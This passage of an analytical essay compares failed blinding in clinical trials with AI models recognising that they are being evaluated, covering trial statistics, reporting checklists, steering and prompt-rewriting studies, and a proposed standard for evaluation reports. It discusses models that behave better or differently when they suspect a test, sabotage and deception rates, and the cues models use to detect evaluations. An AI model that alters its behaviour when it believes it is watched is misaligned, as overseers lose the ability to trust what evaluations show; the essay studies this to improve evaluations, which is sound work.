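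The results also depend on how people guessed. The main clue was a bodily or perceptual sensation, such as muscle tension, for 55% of participants and a mental or psychological benefit for 23%. Szigeti and colleagues add that the average effect on emotional state was much smaller than people's normal day-to-day variation, so few could have noticed it. Side effects therefore probably explain most of the correct guesses. However, feeling energetic could itself have suggested a microdose, in which case the adjustment may have removed part of a real effect on energy.

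The original report, *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing*, tried a simpler correction for end-of-trial outcomes, adding the number of times each person had guessed "microdose" to the statistical model. The difference in well-being fell from 2.5 points to 0.9, although neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The fall could be due to expectations, or to cheerful people guessing "microdose" more often.

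### Comparing people who share a belief

Arandjelović proposes replacing blinding indices with a direct estimate of the treatment's effect. The method compares people in the two arms who gave the same answer when asked which treatment they had received, including "don't know", and then combines the comparisons.

For each possible effect Δ, the trialist subtracts Δ from the scores of the treated people in a pair of groups. If Δ is right, the two sets of scores should now overlap. Let c be the sum of the squared distances of all n scores from their common average, which is small when the scores overlap well. The probability of Δ is then proportional to

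c^(−(n − 1)/2)

Multiplying these values across the pairs gives the overall result. The formula assumes that scores in both groups of a pair follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the treatment has the same effect in every pair.

In Arandjelović's simulated trial of 200 people, each arm contained 60 people who didn't know their treatment, 30 who guessed correctly and 10 who guessed wrongly. Treatment added 0.1 to the outcome. Belief in the treatment added 0.2, and belief in the control subtracted 0.2. On average, these beliefs raised outcomes in the treatment arm by 0.04 and lowered them in the control arm by 0.04. The expected raw difference between the arms is therefore 0.18, nearly twice the true effect. Among people who share a belief, the expected difference is 0.1, which is the true effect.

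The method avoids the indices' arbitrary cutoffs. Arandjelović also argues that it avoids the problem of participants learning their treatment from its benefits, but the insomnia example contradicts this. Everyone who guessed "drug" slept better, whichever arm they were in, so comparing the two arms within this group gives an effect of zero even if the pill works. The method relies on participants with the same belief being otherwise alike across arms, and randomisation doesn't ensure that.

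A trialist can make the assumption more plausible by measuring what shaped the belief. *Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination* (2023) gives conditions under which information about side effects can be used to correct the results of a vaccine trial when blinding has failed. The trialist compares people with the same belief and the same side-effect status, then weights the results by how common side effects are in each arm. Loewinger and colleagues suggest also measuring people's hopes before treatment and their experience soon after it. The correction still fails if an unmeasured trait affects both expectations and outcomes.

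### Better placebos and randomised beliefs

Active placebos can prevent the problem before anyone forms a belief about who received the treatment. In a set of lecture slides, Szigeti (2025) gives the example of ketamine trials, where participants can tell ketamine from an inert placebo but stay adequately blinded when the placebo is midazolam, a sedative. Szigeti defines unblinding bias as the difference between the results of two trials that are identical except that only one is truly blind. Expectations can create that difference by improving results in the treatment arm or by worsening them in the control arm, where participants may be disappointed.

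Some treatments still work when tested against active placebos. Wilsey and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of nine studies (751 participants) that compared older antidepressants with active placebos, mostly atropine. The antidepressants improved mood by 0.39 standard deviations more than the placebos (interval 0.24 to 0.54). The analysis nevertheless concluded that inert placebos may make antidepressants look more effective than they are.

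It is unclear how much the choice of placebo usually matters. *Impact of active placebo controls on estimated drug effects in randomised trials* (Laursen, Nejstgaard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed trials that included both active and standard placebos. Drug effects may be smaller on average against active placebos, but the confidence interval ranged from an important difference to an irrelevant one. The difference was larger and statistically significant in two sensitivity analyses. Laursen and colleagues advise trialists to choose the placebo carefully when a drug has pronounced side effects and patients report their own outcomes.

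An active placebo can also hide which treatment participants received without giving both groups the same expectations. Loewinger and colleagues imagine a depression trial that compares DMT with salvia, another hallucinogen, in people who have tried neither. Participants might be unable to tell which drug they took, so a blinding index would be near 0. But salvia can be unpleasant and might leave people expecting to get worse, and DMT would then look better even if it had no lasting benefit.

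The same objection applies to "deep blinding", in which participants believe they could receive any drug from a long list. This method addresses how easily participants can identify the drug they received. Matvey (2025) cites an analysis in which 94% to 100% of participants in psychedelic trials correctly identified the active drug. A long list makes identification harder, but a powerful experience could still raise participants' hopes.

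Researchers can instead assign beliefs at random. Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, gave 48 healthy volunteers painful injections into a jaw muscle. They separately varied whether the injection included the anaesthetic lidocaine and what they told the volunteers about it. This balanced placebo design can test whether the effects of drug and belief are additive, an assumption built into the simulations of the correct-guess-rate method.

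Patients may object to being deceived, so Loewinger and colleagues suggest a milder version. Everyone would take the real treatment or its control, and some would also get fish oil and be told that it may strengthen or weaken the antidepressant effect. *Using instrumental variables to disentangle treatment and placebo effects* (2016) proposes randomising encouragement, such as a conversation with a caregiver. Because the encouragement is assigned at random, researchers can use its effects to estimate the influence of belief even when belief and outcome share unmeasured causes.

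Another approach is to accept unblinding and compare treatments that are equally unblinded. Szigeti noted in ConsultantLive that about 90–95% of patients in psychedelic trials correctly guess their treatment, compared with about 60% in antidepressant trials. An analysis therefore compared psychedelic therapy with antidepressants that patients knew they were taking. The reductions in depression differed by 0.3 points on a standard scale (interval −1.39 to 1.98). The review *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* treats this comparison as a sensitivity analysis, because separate trials also differ in their patients, treatment intensity and timing.

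### Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test

Suppose a model voices awareness of a test in 80% of evaluation runs. It misbehaves in 1% of those runs and 6% of the rest, so its overall rate of misbehavior is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%.

The evaluator wants to know how often the model would misbehave if it never suspected a test. Discarding the aware runs gives 6%. This estimate is correct only if the model would also have misbehaved in 6% of the aware runs had it not suspected a test, which means the two kinds of run must be otherwise alike.

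The aware runs may differ from the unaware runs in other ways that affect the model's behavior. A blatantly harmful request can look like a test, but the model might refuse it anyway. An unusually easy chance to sabotage a project can both raise suspicion and make sabotage more likely. The table shows how the result changes with the assumption about the aware runs.

| Misbehaviour in the aware runs if the model had been unaware | Overall rate without awareness |
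|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 6% | 6% |
| 20% | 17.2% |
| 100% | 81.2% |

Without any assumption about the aware runs, the rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 81.2%. The unaware runs contribute 0.2 × 6% = 1.2 points, and the aware runs could contribute anything from 0 to 80. Running the evaluation more times would not narrow this range.

*Nonparametric bounds for vaccine effects in randomized trials* (Axelrod, Obolski and Nevo, 2025) applies this reasoning to vaccine trials, where people who think they are protected may take more risks. In its example, a COVID-19 trial, 57.3% of a group given the vaccine had side effects, compared with 22.5% of those given a placebo. Many participants could therefore have guessed which one they received, and traits such as anxiety could affect both the guess and the risk of infection.

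Axelrod and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming the direction of some effects. If awareness never makes the model behave worse on average, its rate of misbehavior without awareness is at least the observed 2%. If the situations that arouse suspicion are also ones where the model is less inclined to misbehave, the rate is at most 6%. Together these assumptions give a range of 2% to 6%. But if the model is more inclined to misbehave in those situations, the minimum is 6% and the maximum is still 81.2%.

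The evaluator can learn more by calculating the misbehaviour rate separately for each type of scenario. Suppose 1,000 runs are split equally between obvious and subtle scenarios, and 200 of them contain no mention of testing. Of those 200, 20 come from obvious scenarios, with two cases of misbehaviour (10%), and 180 come from subtle ones, with ten cases (5.6%). The combined rate is 12 out of 200, or 6%. Weighting the two types equally, as in the full evaluation, gives 7.8%. This corrects for the mix of scenarios, but the 10% rate is based on only two cases.

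Latent awareness adds another error. If the model silently recognised the test in half of the 200 runs and misbehaved in 1% of those, it must have misbehaved in 11% of the truly unaware half to produce the observed 6% overall. The type-hint experiments described earlier suggest that silent recognition does occur.

### Restoring blinding in an AI evaluation

Evaluators can avoid some of these assumptions by reducing awareness before the model acts. The main methods resemble different repairs to a trial.

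| Method | What the evaluator changes | Nearest equivalent in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The model's internal processing | Giving a psychedelic under anaesthetic, so that patients don't feel its effects |
| Rewriting prompts | The wording and layout of the task | Making the placebo look and taste like the drug |
| Using production conversations | The source of the task | Studying patients in ordinary care |

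### Steering against awareness

Abdelnabi and Salem steered three models by editing their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They first trained a probe to distinguish passages of reasoning that expressed suspicion of a test from passages that didn't, and it was 93% to 95% accurate. They then found the 800 rows of weights most closely aligned with the probe's "aware" direction and subtracted that direction from them.

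The table shows how often another model, acting as judge, found signs of awareness in the reasoning before and after this change. The first two results columns show how often it found suspicion of being tested, and the last shows how often it found recognition that a scenario was hypothetical.

| Model | Suspected a test, paired requests | Suspected a test, HarmBench | Recognised a hypothetical scenario, paired requests |
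|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 17.7% → 0.8% | 22.9% → 0% | 32.0% → 7.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.9% → 6.2% | 13.0% → 0% | 31.0% → 23.1% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.7% → 0.9% | 7.1% → 0% | 21.5% → 10.0% |

The steering also worked on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests that wasn't used to train the probe. But the judge could only read what the models wrote, so steering might stop a model from mentioning a test without stopping it from recognising one.

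The last column shows a side effect. A model that no longer treats a scenario as hypothetical may refuse because the harm now seems real, whether or not it suspects a test. Suppressing awareness also doubled the rate at which Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks with realistic details. The model may have been refusing more often because it suspected a test, or the edit may have weakened its refusals directly.

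Hua, Qin and colleagues implanted a habit of writing more type hints during tests, which gave them a stronger check. If steering removes the model's belief that it is being tested, type hints should fall to their deployment rate, whatever the model writes about testing. Their steering made the model act as though it were deployed. However, an implanted habit may be easier to switch off than awareness that arose in ordinary training, so steering may not work on other models.

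Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 used random interventions as a control. Suppose steering cuts voiced awareness in the 80/20 example from 80% to 8%, and misbehaviour rises from 2% to 5%. If a random intervention of the same size raises misbehaviour to 3%, only two of the three added percentage points are specific to the awareness direction. Those two could still include a direct effect on refusal, like the one Feng and colleagues found in QwQ-32B.

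Steering methods also transfer poorly between models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried nine strategies on Kimi K2.5, including four from Anthropic's reports on Claude models. Of those four, only the one based on the contrast between fiction and reality worked, and it changed the model's harmfulness as well as its evaluation awareness. An evaluator using that strategy could not tell whether the model behaved worse because it no longer suspected a test or because the steering had made it more harmful.

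A new strategy in the same study, based on nudging the model to think about evaluation, could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength. According to the study, this suggests that the strategy acts on the tendency to mention testing instead of on harmfulness itself. If so, it may be of limited use for restoring blinding. The result also does not support the idea that Kimi K2.5 behaves well in these scenarios only because it suspects a test, since harm should then have risen as awareness fell.

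### Rewriting prompts to look like real use

Rewriting changes the test prompts without altering the model. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* uses a linear probe to score how realistic each prompt looks, then rewrites the prompt to resemble real use while keeping its meaning. A separate model judges the replies to both versions.

Rewriting 371 strategic role-playing items raised their average probe score by 30%. Across the models tested, honesty rose by 12.63% and refusals by 12.82%, while deception fell by 25.49%. Deception fell most in Claude Opus 4.1, by 29.11%. The models had therefore looked worse on the original prompts than on the realistic ones, the opposite of what evaluators usually fear. This may be because a strategic role-play looks like a game in which bluffing is allowed.

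Behaviour changed more where the probe score rose more, as it would if awareness affected behaviour. But the prompts whose scores rose more may also have been rewritten more heavily. Making a game look like a business negotiation changes the apparent stakes as well as the setting. A second set of rewrites, with as many changes of wording but no gain in realism, would help to separate the effect of awareness from the effect of rewriting.

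The probe is also a weak check on blinding because probes can respond mainly to benchmark layout, as the Llama study described earlier showed. A better score may therefore mean only that a prompt has lost that layout. An evaluator could instead ask the tested model to distinguish rewritten prompts from real ones, as the UK institute did with its simulated coding sessions.

Rewriting also leaves in place any cues that come from the task itself. An evaluator could remove them by changing an implausible task, but would then be measuring a different behaviour.

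### Building evaluations from production conversations

OpenAI has built evaluations from production conversations. The evaluator removes the old model's reply from a recorded conversation and has the new model write its own. The user's request is real, so the evaluator doesn't have to invent a convincing one. The evaluator can then check whether the new model shows evaluation awareness more often in these conversations than in live use.

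Related studies suggest that this can work well, though not perfectly. Biyani and colleagues built the ShutdownMod tests from real sessions, and the judges found them no more test-like than untouched deployment transcripts. But a new model that continues an old model's conversation may notice replies it wouldn't have written, and Li and colleagues found that regenerating the last few messages hardly helps.

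Agents are harder to test this way. A recorded coding session contains the results of the commands the old model ran, but a new model may run different commands. The evaluator then has to rebuild the user's files and software or simulate the results of the new commands, and a simulation can bring back the environment cues that the real conversation avoided.

Rare behaviour is also hard to detect. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no cases. Finding none shows only that the rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000. The evaluator can search for riskier conversations or edit ordinary ones to create more opportunities for misbehaviour. But searching changes the mix of conversations, so the resulting rate no longer applies directly to ordinary use, and editing can introduce new signs of a test.

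## What trials report about blinding and what AI evaluations report

Readers can judge whether knowledge of the treatment biased a trial only if the trialists publish what participants believed. Few trialists do, and the main reporting guideline dropped this item in 2010. AI evaluators publish figures on evaluation awareness, but different evaluators count different things, and few of their figures can be used to estimate bias.

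### A checklist item that came and went

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should contain. A group of trialists, statisticians and journal editors first published it in 1996 and has revised it three times. The 2001 version asked trialists to report "how the success of blinding (masking) was assessed". Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010) explain in *CONSORT 2010 Statement* that the group deleted this request because little empirical evidence supported the practice and because of theoretical concerns, including Sackett's, about whether any such test is valid.

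Trials could still test blinding after the deletion. The group kept only items it considered fundamental to reporting a trial, and left out some that seemed desirable but lacked evidence or consensus. Schulz and colleagues add that authors may report more than the minimum.

The group reviewed the checklist again for the 2025 version, through a three-round survey that began with 317 participants and then a meeting of 30 invited experts (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *CONSORT 2025 statement*). The new checklist has seven additional items but none on testing blinding. Under item 20, trialists should name the groups they blinded, explain how, and describe how similar the treatments were. The group also wants trialists to disclose known breaches of blinding. For example, the report on two trials of etrasimod, a drug for ulcerative colitis, states that investigators broke the blinding for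 four participants.

The CONSORT group still shares Sackett's doubt about guesses made at the end of a trial, but it encourages trialists who collect such guesses to report them in full, along with their limitations.

SPIRIT is the companion checklist for protocols, which trialists write before a trial begins. Its older guidance, *Blinding (masking)*, said it was unclear how to interpret tests of blinding, but recommended that anyone planning one describe the method in the protocol. A trialist who commits to a question and an index in advance can't later choose the combination that gives the best result.

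*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* repeats the doubt about tests at the end of a trial, but encourages trialists to describe any procedures for evaluating blinding, including tests before the trial starts. It says drug trials seem to lose their blinding mainly because the treatments are poorly matched, especially in colour and taste. Before the insomnia trial, the investigators could ask volunteers to tell the pill from the placebo by sight and taste. Sackett's objection wouldn't apply, because nobody's sleep could have improved yet. But the test would miss the dry mouth unless volunteers swallowed the pill and waited.

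The UK institute ran a similar check for AI, using coding sessions that contained no sabotage scenario. It tested whether models could tell its simulated sessions from recorded ones.

### A checklist that kept the question

*TIDieR-Placebo* (Howick, Webster and colleagues, 2020) is a checklist for describing placebos and sham treatments. Under its last item, trialists report whether they measured blinding, how they did so and what they found. Howick and colleagues surveyed experts, 53 of whom answered the first round. Measuring blinding was one of the two items that respondents most consistently rated essential.

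Most of the people invited to take part belonged to a society for placebo research, and Howick and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents may have been unrepresentative. This may explain some of the difference from CONSORT, although Hopewell, Collins and Hoffmann helped write both TIDieR-Placebo and CONSORT 2025. The checklists also have different purposes. TIDieR-Placebo is about whether a placebo passed for the real treatment, and guesses are useful evidence of that. CONSORT sets minimum reporting standards for all randomised trials, including those without blinding.

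Howick and colleagues also caution that failed blinding does not make a trial invalid and that in most exercise trials, for instance, it doesn't indicate lower quality. They included the item to encourage trialists who had measured blinding to publish the result, not to condemn those who hadn't measured it. The guidelines disagree less than their checklists suggest, because none of them requires testing, and the developers of both CONSORT 2025 and TIDieR-Placebo want trialists who do test to report what they found.

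Some specialists go further. *Methodological and reporting recommendations for clinical trials in Nutritional Psychiatry* says trials should assess blinding for everyone they blind, partly because patients rate their own symptoms of depression. *Recommendations for Designing, Conducting, and Reporting Feeding Trials in Nutrition Research* recommends publishing a table of guesses about treatment assignment or analyzing the guesses statistically, for example with a blinding index or a chi-square test. The table is a better choice than a chi-square test, which shows only whether the guesses are related to the treatment by more than chance. A small trial can pass that test because it has too few participants to detect a relationship.

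### How often trialists test blinding

In a 2007 review, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that 31 of 1,599 blinded trials reported a test of blinding. More recent counts cover trials of antidepressants (*A systematic review and meta analysis of the success of blinding*, 2022), sham acupuncture (*Descriptions of sham acupuncture in randomised controlled trials*) and non-drug pain treatments (*Blinding and sham control methods in trials*). Feys and colleagues also looked for such tests in the trials of erectile dysfunction drugs described earlier.

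| Field | Reported a test of blinding |
|---|---|
| Blinded trials in general | 31 of 1,599 trials (1.9%) |
| Erectile dysfunction drugs | 0 of 110 trials |
| Antidepressants | 4.7% of 295 trials |
| Sham acupuncture | 96 of 609 trials (15.8%) |
| Physical, psychological and self-management treatments for pain | 35 of 150 control treatments designed to blind (23%) |

The higher figures come from fields that use sham procedures, which are less obviously convincing than a matching pill. The counts cover different fields, so they don't show whether testing has become more common. They also miss trialists who tested blinding but didn't publish the result.

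In the roughly 14 antidepressant trials that tested blinding, it appears to have failed among both participants and investigators. But those trials may not be typical, because trials without drug company sponsorship were more likely to test blinding and may also have differed in other ways, such as their doses or placebos.

By contrast, in the few trials of newer antidepressants that reported a test of blinding (fewer than 10%), patients and assessors were mostly unable to tell who had received the drug. The success of blinding was not significantly correlated with the size of the drug's effect, either for patients (0.37, p = 0.32) or for assessors (0.28, p = 0.72). However, these correlations and p-values imply only about nine trials for patients and four for assessors, so even a strong relationship could go undetected.

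### Should reporting be compulsory?

This shortage of data is a reason to require reporting. The CONSORT group dropped its request partly because there was too little evidence that testing blinding was useful, but researchers can't gather that evidence if hardly any trials publish the results of their blinding tests.

Voluntary reporting can also mislead. Suppose trialists test blinding in 100 trials and find that it failed in half of them. If they publish 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, readers see 45 successes and 15 failures, and blinding appears to work 75% of the time. Asking for the missing information afterwards seldom helps. Feys and colleagues sent authors 108 requests for details of their methods or outcomes and received details in response to only ten.

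Guesses also help check whether the placebo is well matched to the treatment. Howick and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found 44% of control treatments were inadequately matched to the treatments being tested. A description of the placebo may not reveal such a problem, especially if the trialists didn't notice it.

The main argument against required reporting is that readers may treat the result as a verdict. If Sackett is right, a trial could be labelled "failed blinding" because the drug worked, and the label could then count against the drug. A reassuring result can also mislead, as in the back-pain trial that Gevers‐Montoro and colleagues reanalysed, where the apparent benefit still depended heavily on what participants had guessed.

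A requirement would also give trialists a reason to choose a question that produces a good score. In the same trial, changing the question moved the James index across its usual cutoff. Schulz and colleagues warn that any checklist might encourage some authors to report what the guidance suggests instead of what they did. Webster and colleagues also noted the risk of arousing suspicion.

Most of these objections are to the pass-or-fail verdict. They are much weaker against publishing the counts, wording and timing, which would let a sceptical reader discount the result. A rule that trialists must publish any blinding test they run is therefore easier to defend than a rule that every trial must run one.

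A reporting rule might have some effect. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, which found that journals endorsing CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items. The journals may have differed in other ways, so the review can't show that CONSORT was the cause.

### What AI evaluators publish

AI evaluators have the opposite problem from trialists, in that several publish figures on awareness but each figure measures something different. The table compares the main published results from earlier sections.

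| Evaluator and model | What the evaluator measured | Includes real use? | Compares behaviour with and without awareness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, Claude Opus 4.6 | Unprompted mentions of evaluation (2.3% of interactions) | No | No |
| UK institute, Claude Opus 4.6 | Picking out the evaluation from a pair of conversations (80%) | Yes | No |
| UK institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Runs in which the model considered whether it was under evaluation (96%) | No | No |
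| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which awareness seemed to shape a choice (43%) | No | No, a judge infers the effect from each transcript |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Change in behaviour after suppressing the model's representation of testing | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, six models | How agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles | Yes | Partly, by telling models that they were in an evaluation |

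Opus 4.6 itself judged the paired test, whereas the audit of Mythos 5.2 relied on an investigator and a separate scoring model. The audit can use signs of awareness that the model never states, but its accuracy depends on the judgements of both the investigator and the scoring model, and an outside group couldn't repeat it without access to the model's internals.

Even a simple rate of remarks about testing depends on how the evaluator calculates it. In the UK institute's sabotage study, for example, a conversation with a remark in one of its ten branches counts fully in the share of conversations with a remark on any branch, but counts as a tenth in the average over all branches. Readers can't compare another evaluator's percentage with either figure unless that evaluator also explains the method.

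OpenAI's comparison doesn't need to measure belief, because it compares what agents do in evaluations with what they do in production. This is the most relevant kind of evidence for predicting behavior in deployment. But even comparable decisions can differ in difficulty or stakes between the two settings, so a gap in behavior doesn't show how much is due to awareness. Telling some models that they are being evaluated helps estimate the effect of awareness, although a model that is told may react differently from one that works it out.

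For Opus 4.6, evaluators measured both factors in the bias formula, but in different tests. If the model recognised 60% of the pairs and guessed the rest, as assumed earlier, its simple index would be about 0.6. Anthropic's steering experiments address the other factor, the effect of awareness on behaviour. To estimate the bias in the UK institute's sabotage result, an evaluator would need both figures for the sabotage scenarios. If the index there were also 0.6 and awareness lowered the sabotage rate by 10 percentage points, the result would be 6 points too low. If awareness had no effect on the rate, the model's 80% accuracy would not bias the result.

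Without such an estimate, evaluators have to rely on judgement. This may be why Apollo declined to assess the model formally while the UK institute reported a finding with a warning.

### What the EU's code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, addresses the problem but doesn't require these figures. Developers of the most capable models can choose to sign its safety and security chapter, which commits them to evaluations that have external validity and minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for example by sandbagging.

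Both commitments are relevant to evaluation awareness. A developer that knew its model behaved differently because it recognised a test would have trouble claiming external validity. But the code doesn't specify a measure of awareness or call for an estimate of how often the model mistakes real conversations for tests. Signatories submit their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, so outside readers may not see the evidence even when a developer has collected it.

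### A proposal for evaluation reports

The case for required reporting is stronger for AI evaluations than for trials, because evaluators can answer much of Sackett's objection by questioning copies of the model before the decision under study. The main practical obstacle is that outside evaluators often lack deployment data. A developer could ask the agreed question about its own traffic and give the evaluator only the counts, so no user's conversation leaves the company.

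The following list is a proposal, not an existing standard. An evaluation report could give:

1. The full table of the model's answers in evaluation and deployment, including "don't know". Summaries can go wrong. In the text of their results, Lensen and colleagues report 129 correct guesses and 90 incorrect ones, but these are the numbers of women who guessed scratching and placebo. The counts for each arm give 161 correct and 58 incorrect, and readers can find the error only because the table is there. The deployment row matters just as much, since the ShutdownMod tests looked highly recognisable until the judges gave real transcripts a similar score.

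2. The exact question and the point in the run at which the evaluator asked it. Of the 96 acupuncture trials that reported a test of blinding, 13 left out the question and ten left out the timing. Either one can change the index substantially.

3. The number of independent scenarios, as well as the number of runs and the way branches were counted. In the earlier example, 200 runs of ten scenarios carried about as much information as 19 independent runs. Scenarios built from one template may not be independent either. Trialists have a similar problem when they label every dose of the drug "A" and every placebo "B", because a participant who learns what one label means can unblind everyone.

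4. Confidence intervals that allow for this grouping and still work at the extremes. The usual formula gives an interval with no width when a model calls all 20 evaluation runs tests.

5. The cues the model cites when it suspects a test, with a count for each. In the vitamin C trial, the sour taste of the pills helped explain the correct guesses and pointed to a remedy. Models can misreport their reasons, so the evaluator should confirm important cues by removing them and running the task again. Publishing the details could also teach later models what to look for. A public report could therefore name the kinds of cue and leave the examples to auditors.

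6. A sensitivity analysis that the evaluator planned before seeing the results. After the fact, the evaluator in the earlier example could have reported a misbehaviour rate of 2% by keeping every run or 6% by discarding the aware ones. A plan could instead commit to showing the estimated deployment rate for several possible effects of awareness. With a simple index of 0.54 and a measured rate of 2%, the estimate stays at 2% if awareness has no effect, rises to 4.7% if awareness suppresses misbehaviour by 5 percentage points, and reaches 7.4% if it does so by 10.
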